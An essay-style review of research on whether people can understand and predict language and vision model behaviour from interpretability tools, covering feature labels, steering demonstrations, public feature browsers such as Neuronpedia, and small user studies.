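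Guo and colleagues tested statistical scores, not written descriptions, but their argument also applies to descriptions based only on activating texts, because such descriptions contain no information about what the model does with the feature. Two features that are active on the same texts would get the same description even if only one affected the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the output, and say that a feature can be useful for control even if the account of its role in the model is wrong.

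Ronge and colleagues found that a feature's label sometimes predicts its effect on the model and sometimes does not. When they raised the activation of their best coffee feature, Llama 3.1 completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, as the label suggests. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responds to "coff". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". This effect matched the text that activates the feature, but someone relying on the label would not have expected it.

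Steering can also match a feature's label when the strongest activation does not. Two features in layer 20 were far more active on a marker that opens every input than on ordinary text, but steering them often changed the output in line with their labels, "monetary values and financial information" and "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". The effect also depended on the strength of the steering, which labels don't indicate. The baseline model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Steering a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and the model didn't mention tennis until the researchers doubled the coefficient.

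Apparently, no published experiment has tested whether people who read a feature's description can predict what steering the feature will do. Wang and colleagues used language models as judges, Guo and colleagues measured changes in probability, and Ronge and colleagues interpreted their own examples. The nearest precedent is the occlusion task in vision, which changed the input rather than the model's activations.

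A similar forced choice could test labels for text features. Participants could read a label, a prompt and two continuations, then choose the continuation that the model wrote while researchers steered the labelled feature. The other continuation should come from steering a different feature at a similar strength. If it came from the unaltered model, participants could pick the steered text just because it was repetitive or odd. A control group would answer without labels. The same participants could also predict which new texts activate the feature, letting researchers compare the two kinds of prediction for each label.

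## People using feature browsers and steering demonstrations

Anyone can try predicting a model's behaviour on public websites that let visitors read a feature's description and steer the model with it. Like the experiments, these sites show synthetic images, exemplars and written labels. But visitors choose what to look at, can often try their own inputs, and never receive a score. Few studies have observed people using such tools, and most of those recorded users' opinions.

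### Three public tools

OpenAI Microscope, a website released in April 2020, has pictures of every unit in the main layers of eight or nine well-known image networks (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers), including InceptionV1. For each unit, it shows exemplars and a synthetic image made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. According to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020), the site also has tuning curves and pictures made with a related method, DeepDream. InfoQ (2020) describes the curves as plots of a unit's response to families of synthetic images, so they can show more than the unit's maximum response.

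OpenAI built Microscope for researchers. Producing pictures for a whole network can take hundreds of hours of computing time, and Microscope gives each unit a link so that readers of a paper can quickly check claims about that unit. OpenAI's example is the claim that a certain unit detects cars and is built from a wheel detector and a window detector. Visitors can open all three pages and judge whether the pictures look like cars, wheels and windows, but they can't judge from the pictures whether the first unit uses the other two, because that depends on the weights between them. The announcement still lists more networks as a plan for the coming months and contains no notice that the site has closed.

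Neuronpedia offers something similar for language models and is much more active. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 to collect explanations of neurons from the public, and later redesigned it for research on sparse autoencoders. According to Neuronpedia (2026), by November 2026 visitors could search about 50 million features and other directions by their descriptions. They could also enter a text to see which features it activates, steer a model, and trace the features that led to an answer.

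Each feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, which the site's user guide, *SAE Features*, describes as "a little overwhelming at first". Many pages have a short explanation written by GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 based on the texts that activate the feature most. The page also lists top-activating texts, the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and statistics such as how often the feature is active. Visitors can vote on the explanation, add their own, and type in any text to see whether the feature responds.

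Neuronpedia has a test box because, as Lin and Joseph Bloom write in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a feature's top examples can be misleading, and trying new text is crucial for checking a researcher's understanding. In their demonstration, a feature that seems related to Star Wars responds to a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, two characters from the films. A feature that detects science fiction in general might also have responded, so a sentence about a different film series would have been a stricter test. Lin and Bloom call the test box "a weak form of red teaming" and suggest that GPT-4 could help users write test sentences.

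For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had raised the activation of a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors to the Claude website could reach the altered model by clicking on a bridge icon. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Simon Willison's blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

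Anthropic said it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". The demonstration did this well, but visitors had nothing to predict because its name gave away the effect. The effects of less obvious features are harder to predict. Ronge and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment on the same model, which set a feature called "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest activation. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the unaltered model answered "Walk", and the steered model answered "Walk across the bridge". The label helps explain this answer afterwards, but someone who had seen only the label might just as easily have expected the model to suggest taking a bus.

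A later demonstration accompanies Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, which describes a direction in several open models that is associated with behaving like a helpful, professional assistant. Anthropic and Neuronpedia built a page where visitors can watch the activation along this direction while they chat. Visitors could use it to guess which of their messages will move the model away from its usual character, and then check their guesses.

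### Five researchers and a news classifier

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes in detail how people used SAEfarer, a feature browser for language models that sort texts into categories. In the study, the model sorted news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, and only eight could be active on each token.

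SAEfarer ranks features by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors, since users can't inspect thousands of them in one sitting. It collects the articles that activate each feature and compares the model's category for each article with the correct one. A user can ask, for example, for features linked to science articles that the model mistakes for business. If 200 articles activate a feature and the model makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature's score is 15%. Features with higher scores appear first. Each feature also has a detailed view with the snippets that activate it most, a test box, and a plot of the model's predictions at different levels of activation.

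The participants were five PhD students who researched machine learning interpretability or explainability, and all were familiar with sparse autoencoders. Each joined a two-hour video call that began with a presentation about sparse autoencoders and a tutorial on SAEfarer. They then practised on an example model while the researchers asked questions to check that they could use the tool and read its graphics correctly. Next, they had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely. The researchers suggested questions to explore, such as which features were associated with mistakes and whether any features were surprising. Finally, the researchers interviewed the participants and sorted the comments by theme.

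The participants liked the tool and found the rankings helpful. They scored it 90, 70, 80, 80 and 75 out of 100 on a standard ten-question usability survey, and the average of 79 counts as "good" on the survey's scale. Their main complaints were about missing context. SAEfarer showed only a few tokens around the one that activated a feature most, and the participants wanted to read the whole article. Some of the model's mistakes looked reasonable to them, and without the full article they couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. They also wanted to see every feature that a given text activates, which Neuronpedia already allows for its models.

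The study didn't measure how well the participants understood the features. They didn't have to predict which new articles would activate a feature, or how the classifier would respond to a new article. The practice questions had right and wrong answers, but they tested the use of the tool, and the paper gives no scores. The study also had no control group that explored the same classifier without the features, for instance with a plain list of its mistakes. These omissions are reasonable because Kerrigan and colleagues call the study a pilot and mainly wanted to improve the tool. But the positive comments are not evidence that the participants could predict the model's behaviour better.

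A user who copies a snippet from a feature's examples into the test box may see different activations, because activations also depend on the rest of the article. Some participants couldn't reproduce the behaviour of some features with their own test cases, which was one reason they doubted the quality of the autoencoder. One said that the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to evaluate their own understanding of a feature. The test box can evidently show people that a guess was wrong, at least if they know enough to take a failed test seriously.

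### Other explorers and their ratings

Studies of similar tools also used small groups and relied mostly on ratings. In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), 12 computer science students searched for features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then 20 more to find and check at least one meaningful feature on a subject of their choice.

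Participants rated the tool highly on every question, with averages from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. They gave an average of 4.58 to the statement that the steering display lets users observe a feature's causal effect, though one participant remarked that it sometimes takes several attempts to find anything meaningful. Li and colleagues don't report how many participants found a suitable feature for negative emotions, and they had no comparison group using a simpler tool. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to novices.

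One of the paper's worked examples shows how to test a label. A user searching for superheroes finds two features that seem related. One responds to superheroes in general. The other responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, a hero of Chinese legend, so the user concludes that it covers characters from entertainment franchises. The user found this out by trying heroes that might not fit, which a list of top-activating texts doesn't encourage. The paper presents this as a usage scenario, not as something participants did.

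*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) also tested comprehension. ELIA explains a model's behaviour on three pages, one of which traces the chain of features behind an answer. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with novice or intermediate experience of language models, rated the pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. More experienced students tended to do better, but the correlation (0.30) wasn't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that ELIA helped lower barriers for people with little prior knowledge.

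That conclusion needs better evidence. With 18 people, even a true correlation of 0.6 could have produced this result, so experience may matter a lot. If experienced and inexperienced students did equally well, the questions might not have required much knowledge. A fair test would give the same questions to students who hadn't seen the explanations. Multiple-choice questions about a page also measure whether people understood the page, which they could do without being able to predict how the model responds to a new prompt.

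Evaluations of teaching tools have the same problem. In the evaluation of *CNN Explainer* (2020), a website that animates the calculations inside a convolutional network, 16 people explored the site after a short introduction. They rated it easy to use and enjoyable, and said it helped them learn about such networks. The questionnaire doesn't show what they learned, though they may well be right that the site helped, since learning how a network calculates is a more modest goal than learning what a particular unit detects.

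### Feeling informed and predicting well

High ratings for an explanation may not mean that it helps people predict a model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal's 2020 study compared five kinds of explanation for text and tabular classifiers, measuring how much each improved people's predictions on both original and altered inputs. Explanations clearly helped in only a few cases, and people's ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped.

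The reason may be that people easily overestimate how well they understand a mechanism, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel sure they understand how a zip works until they have to explain it step by step. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without a technical background who used explanations of an AI model. The explanations stated how much each piece of information had contributed to individual predictions, and users had to work out the model's general behaviour. The researchers ran a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers. Participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

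Both studies concern explanations of individual predictions, not features, but the experiments on units and features had similar results. In the nine-network study, people who saw synthetic images were rarely more accurate when they felt sure. Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident about the model whose features they described least consistently. Feature browsers probably have this problem too, since a page with a clear label and ten matching examples makes a feature look obvious.

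More recent studies that show ordinary users a model's internal state have had mixed results. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) let people design a chatbot by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it follows. To measure a trait such as empathy or sycophancy, they compared the model's activations under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The difference gives a direction for that trait, and a circular diagram shows how strongly a new system prompt activates each direction. In a study of 80 people that compared this diagram with an ordinary chatbot interface, the diagram raised users' trust but didn't significantly change their confidence in predicting the chatbot's behaviour.

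A display that makes people trust a chatbot more without helping them notice when it flatters them may leave them worse off. A test of people's predictions is therefore more informative than a measure of trust, and the same group ran one the following year. In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) updated the display after every message so that users could see the chatbot's character change during a conversation. In a randomized experiment, 246 participants predicted six traits from the system prompt alone, then rated the chatbot after talking to it. The researchers report that the display improved users' calibration, meaning how well their judgements matched the model's behaviour.

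This is the best evidence that a view of a model's internals can help people without special training. However, users of this display only have to read a named scale, and they can benefit from it without knowing how the model represents sycophancy. Before the experiment, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* checked that each direction closely tracks its trait (R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Most labels in a feature browser have had no such check, so the result supports showing people well-tested scales more than it supports showing them millions of features.

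### From single units to public tools

A visitor to a feature browser has to take several steps to learn something about a model, and researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

| What the visitor must be able to do | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Recognize other inputs that strongly activate the feature | Good for image units, where people are right about 80% of the time with exemplars |
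| Tell whether the feature is active on an ordinary input | Weak for images, where accuracy falls on less extreme photographs; hardly any for text |
| Predict what steering the feature does | None |
| Predict the model's behaviour from its features | Indirect: people sometimes identify planted triggers |
| Use a browser's tools to correct a wrong guess | Comments from a few researchers |

One reason to doubt that lay users understand features is that browsers emphasize the strongest activations. SAEfarer shows these by default, and Neuronpedia bases its automatic labels on them. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations came from texts about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones came from texts about international conflict in general. Another feature appeared to detect the Space Shuttle but also activated weakly on the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space.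 A visitor who read only the top examples could describe each feature neatly but would often be wrong about when it is active.

Demonstrations add another kind of selection. Anthropic chose a feature whose effect anyone could recognize within one reply, which suits a demonstration but provides little evidence about the millions of other features. Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods produce compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often lack the reliability that safety-critical uses require. In the first laboratory study, however, units that researchers had hand-picked for publication were at most slightly easier for participants than random ones. Selection may therefore distort people's impression of steering more than their impression of what activates a feature, but nobody has compared the two.

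Understanding one feature perfectly is only a small part of understanding a model. In SAEfarer's small classifier, eight features are active on every token, so a 50-token article involves up to 400 activations, and the predicted category depends on their combined effect. The tool's rankings don't establish which features matter because, as Kerrigan and colleagues point out, a feature can correlate with a prediction without causing it. A Neuronpedia visitor would need about 95 years to spend one minute on each of 50 million features without stopping, so visitors must rely on search, which finds features by labels whose accuracy is in question.

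The argument for browsers is that users can ask for more examples, whereas participants in the laboratory tasks saw only a fixed set of references. SAEfarer lets users choose which part of a feature's activation range to view, which allowed its designers to show the weaker activations of the Space Shuttle feature. Seeing examples from the middle of the range might prevent much of the loss of accuracy on less extreme photographs, but no one has tested this on people.

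Users can also enter a text and see which features it activates, which answers their questions more directly than studying one feature at a time. Someone who wonders why a model gave a strange answer can start from the prompt and look up the active features. The test box and steering controls then provide feedback, which many participants in the first laboratory study said had helped them learn. On this view, people who use interactive tools could do better than the laboratory scores suggest, and a visitor who spends an hour testing one feature could understand it better than any participant did.

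Visitors may or may not test their guesses well enough to benefit. People with an idea about a rule tend to try cases that fit it, as Lin and Bloom did with Star Wars. If a test confirms a label that is too narrow or too broad, people will become more confident but no more accurate. Steering has a similar weakness, because someone who raises a feature labelled "sadness" and reads a gloomy story can easily count it as a success, even if raising many other features would also have made the story gloomy.

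The evidence that lay people can do as well as experts at comparing photographs doesn't easily carry over to feature browsers. A Neuronpedia page uses terms such as "logits" and "activation density", and participants in the SAEfarer and ConceptViz studies already knew about sparse autoencoders and also received training. One ConceptViz participant still suggested adding a diagram of the model's architecture to help users connect the display with the concepts behind it. Even ease of use has yet to be tested with people who lack this background.
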